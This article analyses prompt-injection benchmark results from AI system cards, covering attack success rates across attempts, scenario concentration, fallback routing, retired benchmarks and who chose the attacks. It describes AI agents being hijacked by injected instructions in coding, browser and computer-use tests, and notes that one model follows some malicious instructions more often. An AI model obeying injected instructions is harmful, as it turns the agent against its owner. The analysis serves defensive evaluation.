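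The IPI benchmark shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 0.2% for one attempt to 2.0% within 15. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, it would have reached about 3.0%, or as little as 2.2% allowing for rounding in the 0.2% figure, so there is only slight evidence that successes are concentrated in some scenarios. The evidence is much clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, when equal vulnerability would have given 38%.

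When an agent's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios, its owner can remove most of them with a few changes. For example, if the weak scenario involves approving bookings, the owner can require a person to confirm each booking and leave the rest of the agent's work unchanged. A general limit on attempts helps less, because an attacker needs only a few attempts in a weak scenario.

To make such changes, the owner has to know which scenarios are weak, but the system cards give only totals. The 45 coding successes could be spread fairly evenly over the 13 broken scenarios, or 33 of them could belong to one, so the attacker's success rate in the worst scenario could be anything from 2% to 16.5%. A company that tests its own agent should record the number of successes in each scenario and the action each attack triggered.

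### Replacing benchmarks that had become too easy

These tests are recent because several earlier ones had become too easy for Claude models. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5 used Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

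Anthropic has since retired ART because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. It announced the change in the June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, where it also reported that Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Opus 5's 2.0% on IPI can't be compared with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks are different and IPI results stop at 15 attempts, far fewer than the attacker had against Opus 4.5.

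The browser test changed in a similar way. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, which succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The original safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A later version of the test had 148 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the results, reports that without safeguards, attacks broke Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of scenarios and Mythos Preview in 0.68%, a single scenario. A test that the newest model almost always passes cannot measure further improvement. On the 129 scenarios Anthropic used in July, attacks broke Mythos 5 in 55%. Mythos 5 is unlikely to be 80 times as weak as the preview, so most of the difference must come from harder attacks.

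Attack success rates in coding have jumped in the same way. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment, even without safeguards. Five months later, 7.03% of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. The attacker had probably improved, so the increase is not good evidence that Anthropic's coding agents had become less secure. Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable in computer use with extended thinking, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards.

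A fair comparison over time therefore requires testing old and new models in the same run. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 alongside Opus 5, and the newer model did better on every surface. On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the attackers in the coding and browser tests had practised on models closer to Opus 4.8.

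### Opus 5 tested again in September

The September card retested Opus 5 and reported higher attack success rates. On the IPI benchmark, the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for one attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% within 15 attempts. In coding, the share of successful attempts rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27.

By September, the IPI benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Both tests had also started to include *fallbacks*: when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The deployed products also use fallbacks, so the September figures describe the deployed system more accurately. The table gives the September results with thinking enabled.

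| Model | IPI, within 15 attempts | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust model on the IPI benchmark, as Anthropic says. But in the coding test without probes, more than three times as many attack attempts succeed against it as against Opus 5. The results of the two tests differ even when only coding scenarios are counted. IPI attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 0.3% of cases, while Shade, the attacker in the coding test, succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts. The IPI attacks had worked on other companies' models, while Shade had trained on Claude models and on the same scenarios used in the test.

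Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 may explain much of the rise in coding. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in July, so Opus 5's rate would reach 2.68% if Opus 4.8 had answered about a third of the requests. Sonnet 5's results with thinking are nearly the same in both cards, which suggests that the attacker hadn't changed, unless Anthropic carried the old figures over. Fallbacks can explain Fable 5's rate of 9.70% only if Opus 4.8 answered without thinking, because that rate is higher than both Mythos 5's July rate of 0.45% and Opus 4.8's 7.03%. Attacks on Opus 4.8 without thinking succeeded 17.44% of the time, so it would have had to answer about 54% of the requests.

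Anthropic found no such effect on the IPI benchmark, where roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8 and attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. But Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, so falling back to one of them could matter more in its test. If the fallback is the reason, a safeguard against one kind of misuse has made the agent easier to hijack. An owner should find out which model answers which requests and test the system with all its routing in place.

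The IPI rate for Fable 5.1 also rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate could easily be a third of the measured one or more than twice as high. The successes came mostly from computer use. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use and 0.0% for agents that call tools through text, so the overall rate of 1.0% fits neither kind of agent.

Later in September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. An owner should check which instructions those are before upgrading.

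Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1's rates may not carry over to it, because the IPI rate fell by 85% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while the coding rate hardly changed.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's results can't be compared with Anthropic's. In OpenAI's own tests, none of the human-written injections from an earlier competition worked on GPT-5.6. In Gray Swan's test, which also uses human-written injections, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% for single attempts and 20.0% within 15 attempts. An owner who had read only OpenAI's result for human-written attacks would have expected a rate near zero.

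GPT-Red's 3.77% success rate with indirect injections on GPT-5.6 isn't directly comparable to Shade's 0.56% on Opus 5 in coding, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas Shade had practised on earlier Claude models. GPT-Red's drafts don't count as attempts, but all 200 of Shade's tries do. The scenarios and harmful actions also differ. Results from OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra would raise the same problems.

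The IPI benchmark comes closest to a common test, because models from different companies face the same attacks. In July, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. In September it was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic writes that all its models are substantially more robust than the rest, which overstates the gap between Fable 5's 6.5% and Gemini's 9.2%.

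Test conditions differed slightly between companies. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with classifiers and fallbacks in September. It tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead.

### Who chose the attacks

The choice of attacks may favour Claude. Gray Swan builds the benchmark from attacks that succeeded in its competitions. A family of models that participants rarely broke contributes few attacks, so its later members mostly face attacks written for other models. In the first competition, attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5. Anthropic now leaves out models that took part in the competitions, because Gray Swan's attacks tend to work best on the models they were written for. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but successors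 of those models may still be at a disadvantage.

Participants also spread their effort unevenly. Dziemian and colleagues let them switch freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results. This probably didn't distort the ranking of models much, because the models' names were hidden and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. But it means the average success rate across attempts is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

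Several of the organisations involved have an interest in the results. The UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. Gray Swan sells red-teaming to companies like these, and it gives each participating company the attacks on that company's own models. A company that trained on those attacks could improve its score on similar ones without becoming much more robust to new ones. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were involved, which gives some protection against a biased design, but they don't check every figure in a system card.

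Anthropic has more control over its other tests. It wrote the browser test, and it decides which benchmarks to report and when to retire them. But it has also published results that make its products look bad, such as successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and it disclosed Gray Swan's labelling error. The tables are therefore useful for deciding which models to test and where to look for weaknesses.

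To make the decision, an owner needs a test that uses the agent's own tools, permissions and safeguards, and an attacker who can practise on that system. Anthropic used to report a similar test of its own models, a live bug bounty that paid people to attack the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the July card came out.
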